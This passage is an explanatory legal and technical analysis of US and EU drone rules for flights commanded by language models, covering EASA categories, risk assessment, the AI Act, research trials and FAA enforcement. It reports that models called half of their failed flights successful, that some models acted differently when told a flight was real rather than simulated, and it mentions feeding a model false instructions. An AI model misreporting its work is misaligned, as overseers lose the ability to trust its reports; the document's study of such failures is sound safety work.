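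No authority reviews an open-category operation beforehand, so much of the protection comes from the limits on weight, height and distance, and from a human who watches the drone and can stop it. If software replaced that human, nobody would have checked whether it could do the job. In the specific and certified categories, an authority can demand evidence first. The regulation also requires a licence for the remote pilot in the certified category only "where applicable", which leaves room for flights without a remote pilot.

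EASA's wording is stricter than the FAA's for a pilot who has only a chat window. A pilot who asks a model to land might be directing the drone, as the FAA requires, but it is hard to call this taking control. EASA's guidance is not law, and a court could read the underlying duty, the "ability to maintain control", more generously. Still, a firm that relied on a chat window alone in the open category would be going against the agency's stated position.

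EASA also states that nobody may hand over control of an open-category drone to another command unit during the flight. If the model's commands come from a laptop and the pilot takes over with a separate radio, control has arguably moved between units. Read literally, the guidance would forbid the override that makes the flight safe.

EASA probably did not mean that. The statement appears under the operator's duty to identify a remote pilot for each flight, which suggests the agency was thinking of one pilot passing the drone to another. The regulation also defines the control and monitoring unit as the equipment used to control and monitor the drone remotely, a description broad enough to include the laptop and the radio. An operator could remove most of the doubt by describing the two in its procedures as one system under one pilot.

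### The drone's class label and the distance to the neighbour

The open category has three subcategories, and access to them depends on the drone. New drones from a manufacturer carry a class label, from C0 for the lightest to C4. Part 107 requires no equivalent label for ordinary flights.

| Subcategory | Typical drone | Main limit near people |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | C0, C1, or home-built under 250 grams | No flight over crowds; with C1, the pilot must reasonably expect not to fly over uninvolved people |
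| A2 | C2 | At least 30 metres from uninvolved people, or 5 metres in low-speed mode after assessing the situation |
| A3 | C2 to C4, or home-built under 25 kilograms | At least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial or recreational areas |

A warehouse is normally in a commercial or industrial area, which rules out A3. Many experimental model-flown drones use open-source autopilots on airframes that the researchers built themselves. If the inspection firm builds such a drone and it weighs 250 grams or more, the firm cannot fly it at the warehouse in the open category, even with an excellent pilot holding a radio, and would have to use the specific category.

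The firm could instead buy a labelled drone and connect the model to it. In its guidance, EASA warns operators not to modify a C0 to C3 drone in a way that breaks the requirements of its class, unless the manufacturer has provided for the change. The examples concern weight, performance and spare parts, so it is uncertain whether a tool server on a laptop counts as a modification. There is a good case that the label stays valid if the software only sends commands the drone already accepts, but not if it disables the low-speed mode or the airspace warnings. An owner may alter a C4 drone and still fly it in A3, but that does not help at a warehouse.

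The pilot of a C1 drone must reasonably expect that it will not fly over uninvolved people, and must keep any unexpected overflight as short as possible. A pilot who has set a tight geofence and seen the model fly the same job safely many times can reasonably expect the drone to stay over the warehouse. That expectation is harder to defend if the pilot connected a new model that morning and knows it sometimes confuses locations. The American rule against flying over people does not depend on the pilot's expectations, so a pilot who took every precaution may be better protected in Europe.

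The pilot of a C2 drone must normally keep it at least 30 metres from the neighbour, but can reduce this to 5 metres with the low-speed mode on, after considering the weather, the drone's performance and how well the area is separated. EASA's guidance sets that mode at 3 metres per second and adds a rule of thumb that the drone should be at least as far from people as it is high. If the neighbour is 10 metres from the flight path, a drone takes a little over three seconds to reach them at 3 metres per second, compared with two seconds at 5 metres per second. The pilot gains that extra time only if the speed limit still applies when the model commands a faster flight.

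EASA's guidance for A3 suggests another way to calculate the distance, based on how far the drone would travel at its maximum speed in two seconds, to allow for the pilot's reaction time. A pilot with a direct radio link can use that figure unchanged, but a pilot whose commands pass through a model should add the model's delay to the two seconds.

### Allocating the pilot's tasks in the specific category

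In the specific category, UAS.SPEC.060 gives the pilot duties similar to those in the open category. The pilot must check the site and the drone, follow the conditions of the authorisation, avoid collisions with crewed aircraft, and stop the flight when continuing may endanger anyone. UAS.SPEC.060 does not include the open-category duty to be able to maintain control, but an authorisation or one of the regulation's standard scenarios can impose it.

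Under UAS.SPEC.050, the operator must either designate a remote pilot for the flight or, for an autonomous operation, make sure that the pilot's responsibilities and tasks are "properly allocated" during every phase. Part 107 has no comparable option.

The regulation doesn't specify who should take on each task. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-UAS* (2019) assigns the pilot's pre-flight checks of the surroundings and the aircraft to the operator when the operation is autonomous. EASA also suggests recording the responsible pilot's name in the flight log only when the operation is remotely piloted. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) recommends a similar transfer of some pilot duties to the operator in Britain.

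Tasks in flight are harder to allocate because nobody can intervene in an autonomous operation. A human can't carry out the duty to stop a dangerous flight, so the operator would have to give that task to software, perhaps a system that detects people below and lands the drone elsewhere. An authority can't hold software accountable if it fails, so the sensible reading is that the operator remains responsible for choosing the software and for giving it the task.

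The European rules treat a flight that no human can control as an autonomous operation, which describes it more accurately than calling it remotely piloted. The firm cannot comply by naming an employee as remote pilot, because someone who is unable to intervene does not fit the definition. It has to apply to run an autonomous operation and explain who or what will do the pilot's work. The rules work less well when the pilot has a working radio but too little time or information to use it well. The flight is then still formally remotely piloted, and the employee carries the pilot's duties.

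EASA has published little to help an operator allocate functions and responsibilities. Its guidance in *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* advises matching them to the drone's level of autonomy. But a 2019 note, still in the guidance in 2026, says that there is no common understanding of autonomy and its levels, and that guidance will follow once the concept is mature. EASA's question-and-answer page *What are my responsibilities as a remote pilot in the 'open' category?* (2020) tells pilots to check that the remote control works but does not mention AI.

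According to the 2019 note, autonomous operations and those with "a high level of autonomy" are expected to need authorisation until there is enough experience to include them in standard scenarios, which let an operator submit a declaration instead of waiting for approval. A model-flown drone with an override is not autonomous under Article 2(17), but an authority could easily decide that it has a high level of autonomy, so the firm should ask the authority before relying on a declaration.

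### What an applicant would have to show about the model

An operator applying for an authorisation must submit a risk assessment. The usual method is the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA adopted its version of SORA 2.5 in September 2025 through the *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules* reports that the agency's June 2026 rulebook includes this version.

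SORA combines the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft into a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence. In its consultation draft, EASA (2024) explained that a drone at level IV needs a design verification report from the agency, and one at level V or VI needs a type certificate, the approval used for the design of conventional aircraft. A lower-level operation also needs the report if it relies on a safety measure with high robustness. A small drone inspecting a closed-off roof would probably fall at the lower end, so EASA might never examine the language model. The national authority would still have to accept the operator's assessment.

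Under Article 11, the operator has to describe the operation, identify the risks on the ground and in the air, and propose measures that make it as safe as crewed aviation. The regulation has no test for whether the model is intelligent or well aligned. EASA's example of the technical information an applicant can provide includes each flight mode, the flight controller and any system for ending the flight. For the roof inspection, a useful description would list the functions the model can call, the checks the tool server makes, and every way a human can take over.

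The most demanding requirement may be UAS.SPEC.050(1)(h), which obliges the operator to use a drone designed so that a possible failure will not take it outside the planned operating area or kill someone. A wrong command from a language model is a possible failure, and no test can show that a model will never send one. The applicant has a better chance of showing that other systems will contain the effects of a wrong command, for example with a geofence in the autopilot that works independently of the model and a separate system that can end the flight. This argument works only if the geofence excludes the neighbour. The applicant also needs evidence that the drone can stop before the boundary, since momentum and wind may carry it further.

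The same provision requires controls that minimise pilot error and do not cause unreasonable fatigue. An interface that fills the screen with the model's reasoning while the pilot should be watching the sky would be difficult to defend. A short display of the next waypoint, with a large stop button, would be better. Article 8 also requires specific-category pilots to be able to manage automation, workload and decision-making, so the operator should train them to handle the model's errors.

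If another company hosts the model, the operator depends on an outside service. One of the standard scenarios, STS-01, requires the operator to make sure any external service needed for safety performs well enough, and to define the provider's responsibilities. An authority could reasonably expect the same in an individual application. The operator would then need to know how often the service fails, how slow it becomes at busy times, and what the drone does while it waits. A general contract for chatbot access may not include any of this information.

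An operator has to apply for an updated authorisation if a significant change affects the assumptions of the risk assessment. A new version of the language model could be such a change, even if the drone and the pilot stay the same. The operator would be wise to keep using one version of the model and repeat its tests before switching to another. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the operator may not know that its evidence is out of date.

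EASA left the cybersecurity section of the international SORA 2.5 out of its European draft because it considered the provisions not proportionate enough. Operators must still protect their drones against unlawful interference and unauthorised access. If a language model flies the drone, that protection should cover the text and images the model receives as well as the radio link, because someone who can feed the model false instructions may be able to interfere with the flight without breaking into the drone.

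DroneXL (2026) reports that EASA has proposed more standard scenarios for operations at SORA level II and wants manufacturers to take on part of the safety assessment. An operator might then avoid a full SORA if its drone and type of operation already met predefined standards. That would help a firm using a drone as sold, but a firm that added its own language model might no longer be flying the drone the manufacturer assessed. The first changes could take effect from mid-2028, and the full framework is unlikely to operate before 2031.

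### How far the AI Act reaches

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. It regulates AI systems according to their risk, and general-purpose models, including large language models, according to their capabilities. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, reach a drone's maker or operator mainly through the aviation rules that the Commission adopts. The Act lists drones covered by the 2018 aviation regulation among the products to which it applies mostly indirectly. Article 108 requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules, as the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744,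 Articles 2 and 3* explains.

The 2026 amendments kept this arrangement. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the new regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. It amends the AI Act, the aviation regulation and the machinery regulation. The commentary describes a substantial change for machinery but only a technical correction for aviation.

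The company that supplies the language model can have separate duties under the AI Act as the provider of a general-purpose model, including keeping technical documentation. The documentation may help an operator understand what it is buying, but these duties do not make the supplier the drone's operator or remote pilot. The aviation rules still determine who is responsible for the roof inspection flight.

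### The roof inspection under European rules

If the model drafts a route and the pilot checks it, uploads it and can take over, the flight is remotely piloted. It can stay in the open category if the drone is suitable and stays far enough from the neighbour. The same is true if the model sends commands during the flight and the pilot holds a working radio. In both cases, the firm is responsible for the procedures and for the pilot's competence, while the pilot is responsible for watching the drone and stopping it.

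If the firm used a home-built drone, it would need an individual authorisation in the specific category. STS-01, which covers flights within sight over ground that the operator controls, would not apply because it requires a C5 drone flying at less than 5 metres per second. Its rules still show how much space a low-risk operation may need. For a drone of up to 10 kilograms flying no higher than 30 metres, the operator must keep at least 20 metres of controlled ground beyond the planned flight area. Only people who know the risks and have agreed to take part may be on that ground. If the neighbour's yard lay within those 20 metres, the firm would need the neighbour's agreement or a different plan.

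A pilot with only a chat window should not fly in the open category. If the window gives no real ability to intervene, the firm is running an autonomous operation without authorisation and has failed to provide a remote pilot. The employee may also have broken rules, but the firm's breach is more obvious, whereas under Part 107 the employee would be held accountable first.

The main differences for this inspection are:

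| Question | Part 107 | European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Remote pilot in command | Operator and remote pilot, each with a separate list |
| What control must the pilot have? | Ability to direct the drone, including through automation | In the open category, ability to take control at any time |
| Can a flight have nobody able to intervene? | No | Yes, outside the open category, with the pilot's tasks allocated |
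| Does the drone need a class label? | Not for ordinary flights | Usually, to fly near people in the open category |
| How far away must the neighbour be? | No general fixed distance, but no flight over people in the open | Depends on the class; normally 30 metres with C2 |
| Who reports a serious accident? | Remote pilot in command | Operator |
| Who enforces the rules? | FAA | The member state's aviation authority |

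### National enforcement

EASA writes guidance and approves some designs, but it would not normally investigate the warehouse pilot. Article 18 makes authorities designated by each member state responsible for enforcing the regulation. They can suspend, limit or revoke an A2 pilot's certificate of competency or an operator's authorisation. Losing its authorisation could cost the inspection firm more than a fine, because it might stop every similar job.

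Regulation 2019/947 sets no fines or prison terms. Member states decide those under their own laws, so the same mistake can carry different penalties in different countries. National rules also differ on less serious matters. DroneXL notes that Italy requires a visible QR code with the operator's registration number, while Germany makes liability insurance compulsory.

Oversight is heavier in the specific category than in the open category. Authorities must plan audits and inspect specific-category operators, whereas in the open category they rely more on detecting and examining reported breaches. A specific-category operator must keep records of unusual events for at least three years. It must also give authorised inspectors access to relevant data and documents, even if it has contracted the activity out.

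After an accident involving a drone flown by a language model, however, the operator can hand over only the records it has or can obtain, and the AI company may hold the rest. A firm that wants to be able to explain why its drone entered the neighbour's yard should keep its own copy of every instruction, tool call and reply, or secure access to them in its contract with the supplier.

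## Language models flying real drones under a safety pilot

How American and European rules apply depends on what the pilot can still do once a model has begun sending commands. The most detailed evidence on this comes from DroneServer, a tool server from the University of California, Irvine. Ramos Silva and Burke designed it to treat the model as an "untrusted commander" that might misunderstand an instruction or obey a malicious one. In most of their trials, the real server and autopilot software controlled a simulated aircraft. A few trials used real drones.

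### The limits around the model

DroneServer requires a separate confirmation only for the most dangerous of its 98 functions and for some ordinary ones in certain circumstances, such as switching off the motors while the drone is in the air. An emergency landing or return to the launch point never needs confirmation, because a delay could cause an accident.

If the server stops receiving fresh data from the drone, it refuses take-offs and new movements but still accepts an order to land, hold position or return. It also has its own boundary fence, because an operator can leave the autopilot's fence switched off without noticing. All these checks together took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call, so a firm can't reasonably omit them to save time.

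The server writes each of its decisions, including refusals, to an audit log. The safety pilot's radio, which bypasses the server, should still work if the model, the server or the internet connection fails.

In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), a model wrote every line of a control station that then flew a real drone. AI tools also wrote much of the code for the later DroneServer, and one of the two Irvine researchers reviewed the safety-critical parts before any real flight. A firm that downloads such a server for its roof inspections relies on that review or has to do its own.

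### What the simulations measured

Ramos Silva and Burke tested eleven model configurations from four companies on ten missions, which ranged from hovering at 20 metres to surveying sixteen waypoints. They scored 1,037 trials in total, including the real flights and some smaller tests of other models. They judged each trial from flight data and ignored the model's own report of how it had gone.

Six of the missions were ordinary flying tasks, although one of them only involved changing an autopilot setting. On ArduPilot, one of the two main open-source autopilots, eight of the eleven models completed 90% to 100% of these tasks. On PX4, the other, seven models did, and the weakest completed 60%.

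These are good results, but the standard for passing was loose. A drone counted as having arrived if it came within 20 metres of its target. If a neighbour's yard begins 10 metres from the planned path, a drone could end up over that yard and still pass.

In each of the 110 boundary trials, the model was ordered to fly the drone to the same point 50 kilometres north, outside the permitted area. The model declined the order in 48 trials and the server's fence blocked the command in the other 62, so the drone never left the area. This is strong evidence that the fence stops gross errors, but much weaker evidence about a drone flying along the edge of a neighbour's property. Across the safety tests, confirmation steps sometimes failed to restrain a model, while the fixed limits on height, speed and location always worked.

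Long missions had the worst results, with six of nine scored trials failing when a model supervised the sixteen-waypoint survey. In a separate test, a script with no language model started a longer survey. The drone flew for 37.8 minutes and completed all 19 items, even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. The server tracked progress from the autopilot's data, whereas a model had to piece it together from the conversation. For reliable long inspections, it is therefore better to have the model draft the route and ordinary software run it.

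### Failed flights that the model called successful

A pilot who reads only the model's final message can be badly misled. Models reported 62 of the 123 failed trials to the user as successes. That is half of the failures and about 6% of all scored trials.

In 30 of the 62 cases, the model repeated a false success message from DroneServer. The other 32 were the models' own errors. In one message, a model reported that its mission was complete and that the drone was 1,209 metres from the launch point, when it should have been at the launch point.

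In the most common failure, which occurred in 20 trials, the model treated the server's confirmation that the drone had accepted a movement command as confirmation that it had arrived, and sent the next command without checking. The models reported all 20 trials as successes. In the 18 trials where the error was plainly visible in what the model received, the models made no false claims. Better error messages would therefore help, and the firm that sets up the server can improve them without waiting for a better model.

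Models were also poor at keeping time. When told to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 simulated flights. On the real drones, none of nine flights came within two seconds of the requested time. An instruction such as "wait ten seconds for the neighbour to go indoors" is therefore unsafe unless other software does the timing.

### The flights in the cages

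Ramos Silva and Burke flew three small quadcopters with the same frame and motors. One flew without GPS in a 10-foot indoor cage. The other two flew in a 20-foot outdoor net cage in August 2026, with the server's fence set just inside the net. On the main flight day, the server also limited height to 3 metres and speed to 2 metres per second. The safety pilot held the radio throughout.

Of the 27 real trials scored, 25 passed. In the two failures, the model abandoned the mission. In the most demanding task, each model had to roll an imaginary die to pick a compass direction, fly one metre that way and land. Models from five companies all did this on both outdoor aircraft, though the ten successes took twenty attempts. While one drone was in the air, the server rejected a command to fly 30 metres beyond the fence.

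The researchers sensibly call these flights demonstrations and calculate no success rate from them. The flights show that a model can command a real aircraft through the same software used in simulation. The netting and low speed provided most of the protection, so the flights don't show how well a safety pilot would protect a bystander.

A model may behave differently in real flight than in simulation, so the simulated results should also be carried over with caution. In simulation, the researchers had told the models that the aircraft was simulated. For the real flights at the warehouse, they truthfully said it was real, and the model flying the basic mission added a health check that it had previously skipped, which made the flight safer.

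### The safety pilot's legal position

In each real flight, someone wrote the prompt, the model chose the commands, and the safety pilot could take over. If Part 107 applied, the remote pilot in command would be the certificated person the laboratory had designated. That rule has no "safety pilot" role, so holding the radio controller would not by itself make anyone legally responsible for the flight.

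The safety pilot would still be the natural person to designate, since the radio gives that person the ability to direct the drone, as Part 107 requires. The prompt writer had more influence over where the drone was meant to go, but once it was flying, could correct it only by typing to the model or shouting to the safety pilot. A laboratory that designated the prompt writer would be relying on the kind of relay that worried the FAA when it rejected chains of visual observers.

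The answer is clearer under European law. The safety pilot monitored an automatic flight and could intervene and change its course, which closely fits the definition of a remote pilot. It matters that the radio could steer the drone as well as cut its motors, because a person with only a kill switch can end the flight, but dropping the drone is hard to describe as changing its course.

The FAA's rules may not have covered these flights. The FAA has generally treated indoor flight as outside its rules, because a drone in a closed room can't enter the airspace that other aircraft use. On that view, the flights in the indoor cage needed no remote pilot in command.

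An outdoor cage is a harder case because Part 107 has no exception for nets. The argument about buildings works reasonably well for a fully enclosed cage but poorly for one with an open top. A university may also be able to fly for teaching or research under the separate statute for recreational drones, which has its own conditions. A laboratory that wants to avoid the question can easily designate a certificated pilot anyway.

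This doesn't help the warehouse firm, because its drone flies in the open. If the cage flights fell outside the rules, the safety pilot's duties came from the laboratory's procedures. The flights would then be evidence about the technology, but not a precedent for complying with Part 107.

### What an audit log can prove

Suppose the drone has injured the neighbour, and the pilot says the model chose the waypoint that led to the injury. Investigators could start with DroneServer's log, which could show that an authorised program requested a flight to a particular point at a particular time, and that the server allowed it. On the real flights, Ramos Silva and Burke found that timings from the log matched those from the aircraft's own recorder to within 0.13 seconds.

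The log alone would not prove who made the decision, because the server accepts calls from any authorised program, whether a language model, a script or a person is behind it. In the main ArduPilot trials, models issued only about 42% of the 35,313 logged calls. Most of the rest came from software recording the flight or running the tests. To identify the source of each call, an investigator also needs the host application's records, including the user's prompt and each of the model's replies.

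Even a perfect server log can leave out relevant events. Four times, a model tried to call a function that didn't exist. The host rejected these calls before they reached the server, so the server has no record of them. The safety pilot's radio commands also bypass the server. If the drone turned towards the neighbour because the pilot moved the wrong stick, the evidence would have to come from the autopilot's onboard recorder, or perhaps a witness.

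Records can also fail when they are most needed. When the researchers killed the program controlling a simulated survey, the program recording the flight data stopped too. The server and the autopilot kept logging, which is a good argument for keeping records in more than one place. At least 44% of the researchers' trials also had defects in a supplementary layer of recordings, though the records used for scoring were complete. A busy inspection firm is unlikely to keep better records without deliberate effort.

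DroneServer's log is append-only, meaning that the program adds entries without rewriting old ones, but it has no digital signature, and someone with control of the computer could edit the file afterwards. After an accident, the inspection firm probably has that control, and it has an interest in what the file contains. For the trial recordings, the researchers calculated digital fingerprints when they saved the files, so a later change would be detectable if the original fingerprints were kept safe. A firm could send such fingerprints to its insurer or another outside party after each flight. It should also copy the autopilot's recorder promptly, since one of the server's functions erases it.

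A genuine, complete log may still be wrong about where the drone was. On one of the Irvine aircraft, nearby electronics heated the pressure sensor that measures altitude, and air from the propellers then cooled it during take-off. The autopilot treated the change as a climb and descended to correct it, while the altitude display stayed steady. A model could have reported that flight's instrument readings accurately and still been wrong about the height. If the neighbour says the drone was much lower than the log indicates, the log alone doesn't prove the neighbour wrong.

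With all these records, an investigator could often tell whether a wrong location came from the prompt or the model, or whether the autopilot failed to follow a correct command. It is harder to tell from the records whether the pilot was watching and how soon they reacted. A video of the pilot or an account from the second crew member might help more with those questions than additional flight data.

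### Claude in a living space and Astra in an office

The Irvine flights needed a laboratory with a cage, but an individual can now do something similar at home. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude to a Ryze Tello, a small drone with a forward camera and no obstacle sensors. Claude had to take off in a room, find a particular picture on the wall and centre it in the camera's view.

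Gorpynich's program checked Claude's commands before they reached the drone. It estimated distances from each camera image and blocked any move that would end less than 35 centimetres from anything it had detected. It also compared the camera image with the reference picture, so Claude could not simply declare the task finished. This comparison is a simple and sensible way to guard against the false success reports at Irvine.

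The account describes no separate control for a human. Adding one would be fairly easy, because the Tello accepts plain text commands over its own Wi-Fi, and a second program could send "land" without going through Claude. Flying a light drone indoors without this control risks little more than minor damage, but flying over the warehouse without it would again leave the pilot with only a chat window.

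Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, chose a different design for its office drone, in which the model wrote programs that flew the drone. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, written with Andon Labs, the model had to make a drone find a person in an office from a photograph and follow them. The companies split this into five parts for the model to program: building a map, locating the drone on it, navigating between rooms, detecting the person and following them.

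The resulting benchmark, Drone-Bench, runs simulated versions of the five tasks and compares each model with programs that Andon's staff wrote with the help of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat those programs on every task except map-building. When Andon Labs tried the model's work on the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference program did, but it also mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it.

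In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass the whole benchmark (Bloj, 2026, *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*). It did better than AI-assisted humans on all five tasks, so the failure that put Fable 5's drone into the wall is no longer a fixed limit on what models can do. However, the benchmark runs in simulation, so the result does not show that Astra has flown in a real office without accidents. Anthropic also notes that the tests used slow drones and a single floorplan.

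A benchmark can also overstate a model's ability by reporting its best run. Over ten simulated runs, Fable 5 reached the human standard at least once on four of the tasks, but its average reached that standard on only three. The average is more useful to a safety pilot, who has to supervise every flight, not just the best one.

Andon Labs made models write programs because having them order one movement at a time was too slow to follow anyone, and they were bad at it, according to a reply on behalf of the project in the forum discussion *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra also pauses for seconds at a time before each movement of a robot.

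If the model writes the program before take-off, the drone avoids those pauses, but the code is again difficult to review. The program can also react much faster than the person watching it, and asking the model to rewrite it is not a practical way to stop a drone that is about to hit a wall. An office drone of this kind therefore needs an independent stop control at least as much as the Irvine drones did.

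Companies may not want to keep paying the person who holds that control. Anthropic expects that once models reliably pass a standard like this one, companies will face real pressure to treat human oversight as a cost. Cutting a safety pilot who has not touched the radio in a hundred flights would be an obvious way to save money, even though the pilot is there in case a later flight goes wrong.

### How far the drone travels before a correction arrives

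The delays at Irvine and in Gorpynich's room make it possible to estimate what a safety pilot's radio is worth at different speeds.

On the real Irvine drones, Ramos Silva and Burke measured the time from when a model started a decision to when the drone acted on it. The shortest times were about 1.9 seconds on the ArduPilot aircraft and 4.6 seconds on the PX4 aircraft. Gorpynich measured a little over 6 seconds from camera image to decision, including 5.6 seconds of thinking by Claude. The table also includes a button that calls the tool server without using the model, based on the median round trip of about 0.4 seconds in the simulated PX4 flights. The radio delay of 0.1 seconds is an assumption.

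| How the correction reaches the drone | Delay | At 2 m/s | At 5 m/s | At 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent radio | 0.1 s (assumed) | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| Button connected to the tool server | 0.4 s | 0.8 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| Model, Irvine ArduPilot drone | 1.9 s | 3.8 m | 9.5 m | 19 m |
| Model, Irvine PX4 drone | 4.6 s | 9.2 m | 23 m | 46 m |
| Claude, Gorpynich's program | 6.2 s | 12.4 m | 31 m | 62 m |

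These distances don't include the time the pilot needs to notice the problem or the distance the drone needs to brake. They are also correct only if the model starts on the correction at once. If the model is in the middle of another decision, the host may have to wait for that to finish, which could nearly double the delay. Typing a sentence also takes longer than moving a stick.

The Irvine cage was 20 feet (about 6 metres) across. At the permitted 2 metres per second, the PX4 drone could have crossed it before an order sent through the model took effect. The safety pilot's radio, the fence and the net therefore provided protection that the chat connection could not have.

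In one of the real flights, a slow model sent the correct movement command 0.67 seconds after the drone had sunk to the ground by itself. The researchers concluded that a model can be relied on to wait at least a certain time if it is told to keep checking the drone's data, but it can't be relied on to act before a deadline. When a person corrects the model, it nearly always has to act before a deadline.

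At the warehouse, the pilot also needs time to react. If that takes two seconds, as EASA's rule of thumb assumes, a drone at 5 metres per second travels 10.5 metres before a radio correction takes effect. If the neighbour's yard is 10 metres away, even a pilot with a radio is slightly too late. When the correction goes through the model, the drone travels 19.5 metres with the faster Irvine drone's delay and 33 metres with the slower one's.

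If the drone slows to 2 metres per second, the radio correction takes effect after 4.2 metres, leaving almost 6 metres to brake. A correction through the model takes effect after 7.8 metres on the Irvine drone that responds faster, which is uncomfortably close, and after 13.2 metres on the slower one, which is already over the yard by then. A firm that wants its safety pilot to be able to prevent the accident therefore needs both to supply the radio and to set a speed limit that the model cannot raise.

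## Penalties and prosecutions of drone pilots

If a drone ends up over a neighbour's yard, the FAA can counsel the pilot, send a warning letter, suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate, or seek a civil penalty, which is a fine that requires no criminal conviction.

The $75,000 maximum that the FAA advertises comes from a 2024 act of Congress, according to the FAA (2024), but most pilots face a much lower limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inflation adjustments of civil monetary penalties* sets these maximums for violations since 30 December 2024:

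| Who or what | Maximum per violation |
|---|---|
| A company that is not a small business | $75,000 |
| A small business, or an individual not serving as an airman | $17,062 for many violations, $1,875 for others |
| An airman serving as an airman | $1,875 |
| Knowingly or recklessly interfering with firefighting, police or emergency work | $26,116 |

A certificated pilot in command of a Part 107 flight appears to be an airman serving as an airman. The warehouse pilot would therefore risk a smaller fine per violation than someone who flew the same drone without a certificate, but could also lose their certificate. A large inspection firm could owe $75,000 for the same flight. One flight can break several rules, so the total can be much higher than these limits. The FAA reported fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025.

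The FAA also seeks fines against companies. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed a penalty of $289,215 against Gorge Drones, a company in Washington State, for 15 flights to spread fertiliser. The agency alleges that the company had no agricultural operator certificate and that its drone was unregistered and had no airworthiness certificate.

### How a case proceeds

FAA investigators write a report, and the agency's lawyers check the evidence before sending the pilot a notice of the proposed penalty or certificate action. If the pilot contests it, the FAA generally has to show that the violation more likely than not occurred, whereas a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

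Pilots can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency. A law judge hears the case, and either side can then appeal to the board itself, which reviews the whole record afresh, according to NTSB orders. According to the FAA's enforcement manual, the FAA can itself impose fines of up to $50,000 in a case against an individual or a small business. For larger fines, it can negotiate a settlement or refer the case to the Justice Department.

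Until recently, many careless pilots avoided penalties because the FAA could settle the matter with what it calls a compliance action, such as counselling, if they were willing and able to follow the rules. A bulletin of 21 January 2026 ended this practice for most drone violations, according to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2026). Investigators must now send a case to the agency's lawyers if the flight endangered the public, broke an airspace restriction or furthered another crime.

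The roof inspection could easily qualify because, according to Zoldi in *Hammer and Nails*, the bulletin counts both unlawful flight over people and creating an undue hazard under § 107.19(c) as endangering the public. An office that wants to drop such a case needs approval from both its director and the FAA's chief counsel. So a pilot who convinces the investigator that the model was to blame may still face legal action, because the investigator can no longer let the pilot off with advice alone.

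The pilot's own care matters more when the FAA chooses the sanction. If a certificate holder's conduct shows a lack of care, judgement or responsibility, the agency will generally seek both a fine and revocation of the certificate. It may also revoke the person's other pilot certificates, so an airline pilot who flies drones at weekends could lose the certificate they need for work. Jennifer Ambrose, who spent more than 18 years in the FAA chief counsel's office, told Zoldi that the number of cases will largely depend on whether the agency has the staff to pursue them.

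In April 2026 the FAA added a faster procedure called DETER for individuals with no earlier drone violations. It applies only at places and times the agency selects, and it excludes particularly egregious conduct. The pilot gets a reduced fine or suspension in return for giving up any appeal, and the violation goes on their record. The pilot must sign and then pay or surrender the certificate within ten days after the FAA issues the notice.

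That could be a bad deal for someone who doesn't yet know why the drone turned. Ten days may not be long enough to get records from the company that hosts the model, let alone have an expert read them. The inspection firm can't use DETER because it isn't an individual.

### Pirker's flights at the University of Virginia

The earliest important case began in October 2011, when Raphael Pirker flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia. The FAA alleged that he was being paid for aerial photographs and video. It also alleged that he flew through a tunnel containing moving vehicles, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. It sought a $10,000 penalty for careless or reckless operation.

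Part 107 did not exist yet, so the FAA relied on § 91.13, which generally prohibits operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly so as to endanger others. Pirker argued that his model aircraft wasn't legally an "aircraft". A law judge agreed in March 2014, reasoning that the FAA's interpretation could also subject someone who threw a paper plane to the rule.

The full board reversed that decision in NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). The regulations define an aircraft as any device "used or intended to be used" for flight, and the board found nothing in that definition requiring a person on board. Pirker had argued that "used" implied someone on board. The board answered that a person on the ground also uses a drone for flight, whether to take photographs or for fun.

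The same reasoning applies when a firm has a language model fly its drone at the warehouse. The firm is still using the drone to photograph a roof, so the drone is an aircraft and the ban on careless operation applies to the people operating it. The board didn't decide whether Pirker had been careless. It sent the case back for a hearing on the facts.

Nearly everything in the complaint against Pirker concerned how he steered the drone, such as flying it at the person on the pavement. If a language model had chosen that path, the FAA would need to show what the human did wrong, perhaps by proving that he had asked for dramatic low passes or had watched the first one and let the model continue.

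The board also accepted that an agency can announce its interpretation of a regulation during a case, so the FAA doesn't have to write a rule about language models before it acts against someone who used one. The first official answer on whether a pilot using a chat window has the "ability to direct" a drone could come in a dispute over that pilot's certificate.

### The collision near Staten Island

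On the evening of 21 September 2017, a DJI Phantom 4 drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet above the water near Staten Island, New York. The helicopter landed safely with a dented rotor blade, and nobody was hurt. The drone's pilot was flying for fun from a park in Brooklyn, about two and a half miles away. He could not see either aircraft and was following the drone on a tablet.

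Two temporary flight restrictions banned drones in the area that evening, one for the United Nations General Assembly and one for the president's visit to New Jersey. The pilot told investigators that he had not known about either. He relied on DJI's app to check whether he could fly, and it gave no warning.

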